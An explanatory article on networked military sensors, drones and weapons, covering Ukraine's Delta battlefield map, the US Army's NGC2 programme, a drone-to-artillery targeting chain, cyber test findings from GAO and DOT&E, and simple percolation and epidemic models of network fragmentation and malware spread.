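# Connected sensors and autonomous systems in armed forces, and their cybersecurity

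## How sensors, drones and weapons are joined into one network

The Internet of Battlefield Things is a network of military sensors, vehicles, weapons, wearable devices and software that share data and act together. Its devices, called nodes, can include a drone's camera, a ground sensor, a soldier's tablet and the computer that aims a howitzer. Armed forces build these networks mainly for speed, because a target that one unit finds may drive away before a unit with a suitable weapon learns of it. But an enemy could listen to, interfere with or break into any link that carries a target's position to a gun, so the security of these networks matters as much as their speed.

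The idea took its present form in US Army research. In *The Internet of Battle Things*, Kott, Swami and West (2016) adapted the name of the civilian Internet of Things, the household and industrial devices that exchange data online. They described a battlefield dense with sensors, munitions, weapons, vehicles, robots and soldiers' wearable devices that collect and process information, communicate constantly, and plan and carry out tasks with each other and with people. They wrote that some of this already existed and that it would probably dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years.

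In *Next-gen 'Internet of Battlefield Things' on the way* (Cole, 2017), Tarek Abdelzaher, the computer scientist who led the Army's academic partners on the subject, traced the ambition to connect everything to two ideas of the 1990s. One was the Global Information Grid, a Pentagon plan for a single worldwide military data network. The other was network-centric warfare, the doctrine that forces which share information can act faster than the same forces working apart. By 2017 armed forces had already connected ships, aircraft, soldiers and bases. Abdelzaher said the new element was intelligence, in the form of machines that interpret what the sensors collect and regroup when the enemy destroys or captures some of them. The Army Research Laboratory put $25 million into the first five years of that work.

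Kott and colleagues thought a force in a large city might one day have to deal with a million connected devices per square kilometre, most of them civilian. The networks now in service are far smaller. Their prediction that human attention, rather than radio capacity, would be the scarcest resource has proved more accurate.

### The parts, in the order that data pass through them

The network gets its data from sensors. In Ukraine, much of this data comes from cameras on drones, but *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions*, a British paper by Gkelias, Baker and colleagues (2025), also lists sound, infrared, radar and biological sensors. An onboard computer sits next to the sensor. On a drone, it keeps the aircraft stable and on its route, and on some models it also runs recognition software that draws a box around a probable vehicle on the operator's screen. Kott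 and colleagues wanted the device itself to do as much of this filtering as possible, because unfiltered data from so many sources would overwhelm the people who have to use it.

The datalink is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands out and data back. Kott and colleagues expected a consumer's wireless signal to cross only a few metres of air before reaching a fibre cable, while a military signal would need to cross at least a few kilometres. An enemy with a receiver or transmitter can intercept or interfere with the signal anywhere along that distance.

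A drone's datalink connects it to a ground control station, the computer and radio that a crew uses to plan the flight, fly the aircraft and update its software. The station sends the drone's video and coordinates to the data layer, a shared store through which command applications exchange information. These applications are the programs soldiers see on their screens, such as a map, a chat window or a form for requesting artillery fire. The last part of the network is the weapon, which a crew or a computer aims using a position on the map. One machine can combine several of these parts. An attack drone, for example, carries its own sensor, computer and warhead.

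### Delta, Ukraine's shared map

Ukraine's forces use software called Delta to share their picture of the battlefield. In 2014, volunteers from a group named Aerorozvidka were testing reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists and found that reports of a target had to go through a chain of radio calls to reach the artillery. By then the target had often gone, co-founder Yaroslav Honchar told Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a report for The New York Times. The group created Delta as a digital map on which users could mark targets for one another. NATO helped to finance it, but the Ukrainian army mostly kept to paper maps and radios until the invasion of 2022, when Honchar used Delta in nearly encircled Kyiv to plot the Russian columns, partly from civilians' tips.

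Ukraine's defence ministry took over the DELTA combat system in 2023. In August 2025 the minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered all levels of the forces to use it as "the unified source for data exchange", according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

The map is still the centre of the system. Drones, satellites, fixed cameras, radio intercepts and reconnaissance troops all supply data to it, and each object on it is shown with a classification, a position, a time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a red diamond that represented a Russian howitzer. Clicking on it showed when Ukrainian forces had first sighted the gun, how often they had attacked it and which units had carried out the attacks.

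The ministry has added other programs around the map. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes most of them: Mission Control for scheduling drone flights, Vezha for live video, Avengers for automatically recognising equipment in that video, and an encrypted chat. Delta runs on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Front-line troops usually connect to it through Starlink, the satellite internet service, and one Ukrainian interviewed in CEPA's *The Heart of War* said it could also work offline. Soldiers use it on laptops, tablets and phones, with permissions that depend on their role, so attackers have targeted its users' devices and accounts.

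More than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces use Delta, according to NATO's modernisation command, Allied Command Transformation. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reported over 8 million new map objects a month and more than 75,000 video streams a day. The ministry's tally of drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, a figure reported in Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). The tally counts drones that struck their targets, whether or not they destroyed them. Units have an incentive to overstate their hits, because verified strikes earn them points and the best performers get new equipment first, but specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, check the video of each strike.

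Ukraine's Delta system does not connect every drone, although Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that it "fully integrates every single drone, every sensor and every shooting platform". Some drones show detections to their own crew without any connection to Delta. When CSIS studied the system, it exchanged data with Kropyva, a rival program popular with artillery units, but the two were not fully integrated. Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026) reports that Germany signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to develop Delta jointly and bring it into its own forces, but will not have access to Ukraine's combat data.

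### One detection followed to an artillery strike

The sensor-to-shooter chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. James L. Andreasen described the middle of that chain in *Borrow What Works* (2026), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He is a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the command that supports Ukraine's forces. For example, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone might be looking for howitzers behind the Russian line.

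Before take-off, a commander decides which area to search. The crew then enters the type of drone, launch point, route and task into Mission Control (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*). CSIS found that this schedule helps stop Ukrainian units from jamming one another's drones and competing for the same radio frequencies.

In flight, the drone sends video over the datalink to the ground control station, and the pilot decides where to fly and what to look at more closely. The station passes the video on to Vezha. An operator in a command post might have thirty of these streams open at once, chosen by unit and area from a much larger pool, and nobody can watch that many carefully for hours. Avengers therefore scans the connected video in the background and raises an alert beside any stream where it detects a probable vehicle. Ukraine's defence ministry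 reports that the software takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item and identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. By that figure, people must spot the other 30 percent themselves.

The alert only prompts the operator to look at the image and decide what it shows. The operator claims no more than the evidence supports, choosing "howitzer" if the barrel is clearly visible and "unknown" if it is not. Publishing the result to the map creates a record with coordinates, time, image, source and the operator's handle. Everyone with permission to view that part of the map receives it at once, so several people can work on it in parallel. An analyst may correct the classification, an electronic warfare team may add that it has detected a transmitter at the same spot, and a gun battery can ask the drone crew by chat whether the howitzer is still there.

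Someone must then decide whether to attack. In Ukrainian practice this is usually the commander responsible for that stretch of ground, who is given the authority in advance and can decide without asking a distant headquarters each time. Higher commanders still set the priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and they can see the record and intervene. If the local commander chooses artillery, the staff can use Target Hub, a Delta module for fire missions, to create the target and assign it to a unit on the map, as Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* describes.

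The battery mainly receives a set of coordinates. Some guns can receive them over a direct connection. In July 2024 the ministry announced that it had linked Delta to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system for Krab howitzers and Rak mortars. Without such a connection, a soldier has to pass on the coordinates by hand or voice. The battery then works out direction and elevation, and its crew fires.

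The drone stays overhead if it can. Its video shows where the shells land, its crew sends corrections, and the commander decides whether to fire again, send an attack drone or stop. The outcome is added to the howitzer's record in Delta, so that the next unit does not waste shells on it if it has already been destroyed.

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five. This is one officer's estimate, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the network could save all of that time by reducing calls and waiting.

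Much of the US Army still has those calls and waits. Andreasen describes a drone crew that reports a position by voice or chat and sends a screenshot to a staff section. Someone enters the target into the Command Post Computing Environment, the program behind the headquarters map, and someone types it again into the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which handles fire missions. If a copy is on a classified network, the company commander or an ally who needs it may be unable to open it. Andreasen wants the Army to license Delta, so he makes the comparison as an advocate. But Driscoll conceded the main point when he said "Ours does not" of the American system in the same Senate testimony.

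### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's own remedy is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one body of data that all applications use. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers. The transport layer consists of communications links, including satellite connections, ground radio links and private 5G, a mobile phone network that the Army runs for itself. The infrastructure layer is the computing hardware, including servers that can process data near the front. Above these are the shared data layer, which Army officials call "the heart of NGC2", and the applications. Because the layers are separate, the Army can change a radio or an application for one unit without changing the rest. More than 60 companies now contribute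 pieces of the system.

A battalion and its higher headquarters tried an early version in March 2025. That July the Army gave a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company, an 11-month, $99.6 million agreement to build a prototype for a whole division, the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. The 25th Infantry Division was to get a first set of data and applications through a separate competition, in addition to communications equipment from an earlier programme. From September 2025 the two divisions tested the prototype in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, Ivy Mass and Lightning Surge. An Army memo that year raised alarm about the prototype's security.

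The largest test, Project Convergence-Capstone 6, ended in July 2026 at Fort Irwin in the Californian desert, where the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 against a dedicated opposing force. On July 29 the Army announced that the system was ready to scale across the force, but it published little evidence to support this. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) credits NGC2 with shortening the time from target to strike but gives no measured times. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized" and expected to spend another year refining how his soldiers fight with it. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that senior officials also admitted that some of the hardware had problems in the heat. The Army appears to have decided in July to field NGC2 while continuing to improve it.

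Fielding since then has been uneven. III Armored Corps in Texas is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers, which replace a battlefield network the Army began fielding in 2004, and will get the data and applications later. I Corps, which oversees troops across the Pacific, is to receive all four layers, with software deliveries starting in October 2026. On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a $162.8 million contract, which could grow to $1.8 billion, to continue work on the common data layer it has built with Palantir, Raft and Striveworks. Nine other companies will share $93.6 million over a year to write applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

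Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, the I Corps commander, hopes to have NGC2 across his formation by the end of fiscal 2027, in September 2027. He told reporters that this depends on resources he does not control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army had asked for $904 million for NGC2 in its 2027 budget, and Congress had not yet settled the request in October.

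### Remote control, automation and autonomy

In the howitzer example, a person chose the search area, judged the image, ordered the attack and fired the gun. Military networks differ in how many of these decisions they leave to people, and their machines may be remotely controlled, automated or autonomous. A person steers a remotely controlled machine continuously over a datalink. An automated machine carries out a task that a person set beforehand, such as following a route or keeping a camera on a chosen object. An autonomous machine chooses among possible actions as circumstances change. At the extreme, it would search for, select and attack a target without any further human decision.

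A single flight can combine remote control and automation. A pilot may steer an attack drone, mark a vehicle on the screen, and let the onboard software keep the drone aimed at it for the last seconds if jamming (radio noise that drowns out the signal) cuts the link. This is automation because a person picked the target, though manufacturers and journalists often call it autonomy. Andreasen found that many experienced Ukrainian pilots still prefer to fly the final approach by hand, because they hit more often than the software does and can tell when the software has locked on to the wrong thing. Systems that go from search to attack on their own remain uncommon, he writes.

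The network itself can also be autonomous. Kott and colleagues argued that software would have to allocate radio channels and reroute traffic almost entirely without human help, because soldiers under fire cannot stop to configure thousands of devices. Abdelzaher gave the everyday example that people can rarely connect a laptop to a projector without trouble.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

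The attack surface of such a network is every point where an enemy could put data in, take data out or disrupt the network. In the howitzer example, these points include the drone's camera and software, the radio link, the control station, the cloud servers, the operator's account and the connection to the guns.

Confidentiality means keeping data secret. If Russian troops can pick up the drone's video, they learn that someone has found their howitzer, and they can move it before the first shell arrives.

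Integrity means keeping data correct. If an intruder changes one digit of the coordinates as they pass from the map to the battery, every device still works and every screen looks normal, but the shells land on an empty field or on Ukrainian soldiers. Kott and colleagues point out that an enemy can do the same kind of damage without touching the software, by showing the sensor something false. For example, the enemy could place a wooden howitzer in the sensor's view.

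Availability means that people can get data and services when they need them. If jamming cuts the video or the command post loses its internet connection, the battery may be unable to use the record of the howitzer, even if that record is secret and correct. Kott and colleagues list cut fibre cables and lost power sources among the threats to availability.

The three can conflict. Stricter login checks protect secrecy, but they can lock out a crew that needs the map in the next two minutes. Suspicion of an attack can also do harm, even if the attack failed or never took place. Kott and colleagues warned that soldiers who suspect that the enemy controls part of the network will make poorer use of it.

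## What connection gains and what it exposes

Each connection that shortens the time between detecting a target and firing on it also gives an enemy something more to attack. Before adding a connection, an armed force has to weigh the time it would save against the chance that an enemy will exploit it and the damage that could follow.

### Attack surface, vulnerability, threat and risk

The attack surface is every point open to an enemy, whether or not it has a flaw. It is distinct from a vulnerability, a threat and a risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, explained those three terms in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), using definitions from the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body.

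A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to gain access to a system or to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat is anything that can exploit a vulnerability, on purpose or by accident. Risk depends on the threat's intent and capabilities, the system's vulnerabilities, and how serious the consequences would be.

A USB socket on a ground control station is part of the attack surface even if nobody ever misuses it. The station has a vulnerability if it opens any file on a memory stick without checking it. An enemy agent with a memory stick is a threat, and so is a soldier who unknowingly brings an infected one from home. The risk also depends on what the station does. Malicious software is a nuisance on a station that only replays old video, but it could kill people if the station sends coordinates to a gun battery.

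Removing the socket would shrink the attack surface, whereas correcting the software would remove the vulnerability without changing the attack surface. A crew cannot remove the radio from a remotely controlled drone, so the crew has to rely on correcting the software.

The size of an attack surface is therefore a poor measure of risk. Ten well-protected entry points may be safer than one unprotected one. A new connection can reduce risk if it delivers software patches sooner. GAO found that some deployed weapons could receive patches only after returning to particular locations, and operated with known vulnerabilities until then.

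### The attack surface of one drone unit

A small reconnaissance unit might have a drone, a ground control station, a laptop for planning and maintenance, a tablet that displays the shared map, and a satellite internet terminal. The table lists the main points where data enter or leave the unit.

| Part | What passes through it | What an enemy might achieve there | Needs the internet? |
|---|---|---|---|
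| Camera | Light from the scene below | Make a decoy look like a target | No |
| Satellite navigation receiver | Timing signals | Deny or falsify the drone's position | No |
| Control and video radio | Commands to the drone, video from it | Block the link, watch the video or interfere with commands | No |
| Drone's maintenance port | Software, settings, flight logs | Alter the software or copy the logs | No |
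| Spare parts | Software already inside the component | Introduce a fault before the unit owns the part | No |
| Planning laptop | Maps, routes, updates, memory sticks | Learn the launch point or change the route | For some downloads |
| Ground control station | Commands, video, coordinates | See the operator's screen or change what it sends | To reach headquarters |
| Tablet and user account | Map records, chat messages | Read the map or add a false target | Usually |
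| Satellite internet terminal | All traffic to headquarters | Cut the unit off | Yes |

The maintenance port is easy to overlook because nobody uses it in flight. On the ground, a technician plugs in a cable to load new flight software, adjust settings or copy the record of the last mission. The port therefore has direct access to the software that keeps the aircraft stable and on course. A designer may have put few checks on it, assuming that anyone with a cable can be trusted. GAO described the same assumption in industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as a ship's engines and fire suppression. Manufacturers originally designed these systems for trusted environments, and many have no security controls.

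The planning laptop exchanges files with almost everything else in the unit. It receives maps from headquarters and updates from manufacturers, and it passes routes and software to the drone. An intruder who reads its files might learn where the crew will stand at launch, which could be worth more to an enemy than the drone. If several crews share the laptop, a bad file on it could reach all their aircraft.

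A unit also depends on equipment it does not own. The drone needs satellites to find its position, and the command post needs electricity. GAO warned that an attack on such an outside system can stop a weapon from doing its job even if the weapon itself is untouched.

### Systems kept off the internet

An air gap, meaning the lack of any direct connection to outside networks, protects a system less than it seems to. Several US programme officials told GAO that weapon systems were more secure than other systems, and noted that weapons typically had no direct internet connection. In the drone unit, however, five of the nine points in the table need no internet connection. If the crew switched off the satellite terminal and never used the tablet online, an enemy could still jam the radio, falsify the navigation signal or tamper with a spare part. The drone would also receive files from a laptop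 that had downloaded some of them from the internet.

GAO gave examples from larger weapons. People carry data into air-gapped systems on USB devices and compact discs. Radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside by design. Some weapons have no network connection but depend on other equipment, such as an electrical system, that connects to the public internet.

Intruders can also reach computer systems by physically entering a building. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads an independent office that judges how weapons would perform in combat. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), its cyber programme sent teams on nine missions to test the physical security of military buildings. The teams found weaknesses at multiple sites that let them reach computer systems, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

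Disconnection keeps out some attackers. In one test that GAO reviewed, the weapon resisted people attacking from a distance but failed against authorised users and "near-siders", unauthorised people who can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors on a ship's tour. An air gap therefore forces an enemy to get close, recruit someone or tamper with something that the unit will bring inside. These are real obstacles, especially for an enemy who wants to attack a thousand units at once. However, disconnection also means that the crew gets its updates late and has to carry data by hand, which uses up the time that a network is supposed to save.

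### The case for connecting

The argument for connecting a force has three premises:

1. The side that finds and strikes targets faster has an advantage.
2. Connecting sensors, commanders and weapons makes a force faster.
3. The gain from connecting is greater than the loss from exposure to attack.

If all three premises hold, armed forces should connect their sensors and autonomous systems, and the remaining question is how to protect the connections. The evidence is strongest for the second premise and weakest for the third.

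Some of the best measurements of what connection gains come from air combat. In 2005, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, analysed a US Air Force trial from the 1990s that included more than 12,000 training sorties. Some fighter pilots shared what their radars detected over Link 16, a military datalink, while others had only voice radio. Those with the datalink shot down about two and a half times as many opponents for each aircraft they lost. This is good evidence that connection can help a force win. The pilots benefited both from knowing more and from knowing it sooner. The trial did not measure what happens to pilots who depend on the datalink when an enemy attacks it.

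On land, the evidence that speed leads to victory is mostly indirect. A howitzer crew that moves soon after firing will escape a slow response but may not escape a fast one. However, speed is little use to a battery without shells, and responding faster leaves less time to notice that the coordinates are wrong or that the target is a wooden decoy. Ukraine's experience is also a reason not to expect too much of speed, because its forces have used Delta since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion and the war was still going on in October 2026.

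Evidence that connection saves time is easier to find but rarely precise. The shorter wait for Ukrainian artillery is one officer's estimate, and the US Army has published no strike times for NGC2. Neither case had a control group, so better training or more drones may explain part of the improvement.

Connection brings a different kind of gain in air defence, where the Army's Integrated Battle Command System joins Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and Sentinel surveillance radars in one network. Soldiers at any of its operations centres can direct an engagement with data from several radars, and a launcher no longer depends on its own battery's radar. Sherman (2025) reported in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* that soldiers used the system on 2 October 2025 to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles in what the Army called a contested environment.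 The test shows that the connected system can intercept cruise missiles, but not how much worse an unconnected battery would have done.

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a single track, accurate enough to aim a missile. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. An aircraft overhead can detect it earlier and send the ship measurements that the ship could not have obtained alone. The crew can then prepare to fire sooner and may have time for a second shot.

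### Whether the gain exceeds the loss

The premise that connection is worth the exposure is a comparison, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let *g* be the benefit of connection in a battle where the network works. Let *l* be the loss in a battle where an enemy breaks or corrupts it. Both are relative to the same force fighting without a network. If *p* is the probability that the enemy succeeds, connecting is worthwhile when

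(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*, which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

For example, if the loss would be four times the gain, a force should connect only when the enemy's chance of success is below one in five. If the loss and the gain are equal, the limit is one in two.

Military planners do not have reliable values for these quantities. They can learn something about *g* from exercises, but public cyber tests tend to produce verdicts such as "survivable" or "not survivable" rather than probabilities. An enemy can also change *p*, because the more a force depends on its network, the more effort it is worth putting into breaking it. GAO pointed out that an attacker who already has full access may wait for an opportune time, so a network that has worked every day for a year could still fail on the day of the main battle.

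The loss depends partly on how many activities share the same equipment. If artillery, supply and air defence each have a separate computer system, an enemy has to break into all three to stop them all. DOT&E found that cloud computing had made data sharing far easier but had concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. It also found that dependencies between systems and networks made local vulnerabilities more dangerous.

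This is a good argument against connecting everything to everything, but a weaker one against connecting at all. In the howitzer example, the gun battery needs coordinates from the map but does not need to be able to change the drone's software. A force can allow the coordinates through and block software changes, which keeps most of the speed and reduces the exposure. GAO illustrated the danger of neglecting such barriers with the 2013 attack on Target, an American retailer. Attackers entered through a refrigeration and heating contractor, reached the payment system on the same network, and stole data on 41 million customers.

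### Chinese writing on attacking networks

The strongest version of the objection comes from Chinese military theorists, who treat it as a plan for winning wars. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study of their publications, Jeffrey Engstrom found that they describe modern war as a contest between "operational systems", each made up of sensors, command posts, weapons and the links between them. They argue that a force can win by paralysing the opposing system, without having to destroy most of its troops and equipment.

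Engstrom found several ways of doing this in the Chinese texts. An attacker can degrade the flow of information by jamming or striking datalinks, or attack essential functions such as command and reconnaissance. An attacker can also disrupt the enemy's timing, so that too much time passes between finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. In the howitzer example, the drone, the commander and the guns could all survive, and the strike would still fail because the coordinates arrived after the howitzer had left.

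These writings are evidence of what Chinese officers want to do, not of what they could do against a defended network. They also give little support to staying unconnected, because the same theorists want China's forces to build their own integrated system. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power described a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which China's forces would use their own networks and artificial intelligence to find and strike weak points in the American system. Chinese planners appear to accept that connection makes a force stronger, which is why they want to break their opponent's connections. Given their doctrine, it is unwise to estimate a network's value from exercises in which nobody attacks it.

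### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

GAO examined cyber tests carried out on major US weapons programmes between 2012 and 2017. Such programmes include aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites, and most of the weapons were still in development. In nearly all the programmes that went through operational testing in those years, testers found vulnerabilities that could have stopped the mission.

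The testers often needed little time or skill. In one case, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or free software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One team could watch the operators' screens live, and another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

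Operators frequently failed to notice attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. When another team rebooted a system to put it out of action, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. In another case, an intrusion alarm worked correctly, but the crew had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

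Some programmes already knew about the problems from earlier tests. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in a previous assessment, and testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on an error by the contractor.

Programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers received design information and access that an enemy would lack. The test organisations replied that a capable enemy can spend months or years acquiring both, while a test usually lasts a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. This reply is convincing for an enemy such as China or Russia, but less so for a small armed group. A test official also told GAO that the time it takes to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker would not care whether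 it took hours or days.

These findings are now old. GAO withheld the names of the weapons, and their makers may have fixed the faults before any soldier used them. In 2014 the Pentagon began to apply its cybersecurity rules to weapons, but the change mainly affected new programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. Some of the weapons now reaching units therefore date from when the Pentagon paid little attention to their cybersecurity.

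### Findings from fiscal 2025

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 is more recent but less detailed. The office assessed whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning able to withstand the physical, electronic and cyber attacks they would face in combat. It judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years it had judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent. The rise to 50 percent may reflect better security, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend, especially since the office assesses different systems each year.

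The public cannot learn the test result for most individual networks. Sometimes the result is classified, but officials with the right clearance can still act on it. In other cases nobody has run the test, so the commanders who depend on the network do not know either.

The Army's air defence network has both problems. DOT&E completed a classified evaluation in March 2023 and, in its annual report for fiscal 2024, was still asking the Army to finish and demonstrate the recommended corrections. The public cannot tell whether any of those corrections concerned cybersecurity. Problems with the simulation software delayed a new round of tests until June 2025. The tests were to include a search for vulnerabilities, a simulated enemy attack, and a separate test combining cyber attack with electronic warfare. DOT&E expected the Army to finish them in early 2026 and planned to classify the resulting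 report as well.

The Command Post Computing Environment is the program behind the US Army's headquarters map. In *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)*, a chapter of the previous year's report, DOT&E judged it survivable against cyber attack when trained Army cyber defenders protect it with their own tools. A command post without those specialists may be less safe. The Army held no further tests in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E stopped overseeing the program that July because the planned testing was complete. The judgement does not cover NGC2, which has a different design and software.

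The Navy declared the original Cooperative Engagement Capability fully operational in 2005, but 20 years later evaluation of the versions now at sea was still unfinished. DOT&E has classified the cyber results for the version on Zumwalt-class destroyers. It lacks enough data to judge the versions on the newest aircraft carriers and on cruisers and destroyers with an upgraded combat system. Mechanical and electrical faults on the cruiser USS Chosin cut short one round of general testing in March 2025. Maintenance and other fleet priorities prevented tests on the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford. DOT&E now expects to publish its evaluations after testing ends in fiscal 2028.

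The Navy tested the Ford's cybersecurity in port in March 2024 and tested the ship's combat system at a land site that was not accredited for that purpose. The Navy believes it has enough data to judge the whole class of ships, but DOT&E, which oversees its testing, disagrees. The two have not agreed on cyber tests at sea.

The F-35 fighter has had the clearest shortage of tests. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of the same annual report, records that testers held only three of the nine cyber events planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because the test team lost many of its staff. The programme's spending priorities further reduced the team's opportunities to test. For tests on the aircraft itself, the team had only permanently grounded jets that software developers also needed, so testers had to avoid attacks that might damage them. The programme planned to provide a retired test aircraft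 solely for cyber work by the end of 2025.

The US services had received 812 F-35s by September 2025. The programme has fixed many of the aircraft's cyber faults, but testers found more in the three test events they held. DOT&E does not say how many remain or how serious they are. Every year since fiscal 2022, it has recommended deeper tests of the jet, its training systems and the software that manages its maintenance.

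US Cyber Command uses the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of linked tools and data systems, for its own operations. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the architecture could keep supporting missions under cyber attack.

The most encouraging finding comes from military exercises, where DOT&E observed that red teams, testers who attack a system as an enemy would, were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Its cyber programme supported more than 70 assessments in fiscal 2025, many of which used these teams. DOT&E published no figures on the red teams' difficulty, and it also reported that they need more resources to increase their capabilities. Better defences probably explain some of the difficulty, but a well-funded enemy might find the networks easier to enter.

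## How messages and malware spread through the same links

An intruder who breaks into one node of a battlefield network may be able to reach others through its connections. The same connections carry orders, video and target positions, so a commander who adds links to spread messages may also help malware (malicious software) spread. Researchers have used the geometry of randomly placed points to study whether a message can cross such a network at all, and the theory of epidemics to study whether something that passes from node to node will persist.

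### When scattered nodes form one network

Suppose that soldiers, vehicles and sensors lie at random across flat ground, with no phone masts or satellite terminals. Any two nodes within radio range can exchange data, and each node relays messages for the others. If there are *d* nodes per square kilometre and each radio has a range of *r* kilometres, the mean number of neighbours is

*k* = *d* × π × *r*²,

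which is the density multiplied by the area of the circle that a radio covers. Farooq and Zhu (2017), in *Secure and Reconfigurable Network Design for Critical Information Dissemination*, applied this formula to the Internet of Battlefield Things. They assumed random positions because planners would struggle to keep track of a large number of nodes. The assumption suits units that relay data to one another by radio. It does not suit Ukraine's Delta, whose front-line users mostly connect by satellite.

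When *k* is low, the nodes form many small, separate clusters. As *k* rises, the clusters merge, and above a critical value one of them stretches across the whole area. Percolation theory describes this change. *Percolation Processes and Wireless Network Resilience to Degree-Dependent and Cascading Node Failures* (2009) defines the critical density for an infinite network as the density above which a node has a nonzero chance of belonging to an infinite cluster.

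*High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012), a paper on flying fast among randomly placed trees, gives the best estimates of the critical value of *k*. Mathematicians had proved only that the value lies between 2.184 and 10.558, but computer calculations put it between 4.508 and 4.515 with 99.99 percent confidence.

If links joined nodes at random, regardless of distance, the critical value would be only 1. The review *Spatial Networks* (2010) notes that scattered nodes would behave this way in a space with infinitely many dimensions. On flat ground, a node's neighbours tend to be close to each other too, so many links duplicate existing routes instead of reaching new nodes.

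With six nodes per square kilometre and a range of 0.5 km, *k* is 4.71, just above the critical value. If an enemy destroys a tenth of the nodes at random, *k* falls to 4.24 and the network breaks into fragments, so a message from one side of the area can no longer reach the other. Losing slightly more than 4 percent of the nodes would be enough to cause this. The surviving radios still work and have about four neighbours each, so a soldier who checks only the nearest connections may notice nothing wrong.

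The survivors could reconnect the network by increasing their radio range from 500 metres to about 516. This would take about 13 percent more power if, as Farooq and Zhu assume, the power a radio needs grows with the fourth power of its range.

In a network of a few hundred nodes, the change is more gradual than in an infinite one, so some networks slightly below the critical value still have a route across and some slightly above it do not. Even at *k* = 4.71, nearly 1 percent of nodes have no neighbours and others belong to small, isolated groups. A planner would therefore want *k* to be well above 4.5.

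### Malware on the same network

Now suppose that malware gets into one node. It crosses from an infected node to each uninfected neighbour at a rate *b* per hour, and crews clean each infected node at a rate *c* per hour. Cleaning removes the malware but not the flaw that let it in, so the node can catch it again. If *i* is the share of nodes infected, the simplest approximation is

change in *i* per hour = *b* × *k* × *i* × (1 − *i*) − *c* × *i*.

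The first term counts new infections and the second counts nodes cleaned. When very few nodes have the malware, new infections outnumber cleaned nodes only if *b* × *k* / *c* is greater than 1. In that case, the infected share settles at 1 − *c* / (*b* × *k*). If the ratio is below 1, the malware dies out.

The following rates are invented for illustration. Suppose the malware takes ten hours on average to cross a given link, so *b* is 0.1, and *k* is still 4.71. If crews clean an infected node after two and a half hours on average, *c* is 0.4, the ratio is 1.18 and about 15 percent of nodes stay infected. If they clean it after two hours, *c* is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.94 and the malware dies out without the force losing any links.

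Cutting links would work much less well. With *c* at 0.4, the crews would have to bring *k* below 4 to stop the malware. The network fragments at about 4.5, so they would break their own communications first.

Malware spreads more easily in a denser force, but the network is less likely to fragment. With 60 nodes per square kilometre and the same radios, *k* is about 47, and crews would have to clean each infected node within 13 minutes on average. They could instead reduce the radios' range to about 160 metres, which would bring *k* back to 4.71.

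### Why the approximation is rough

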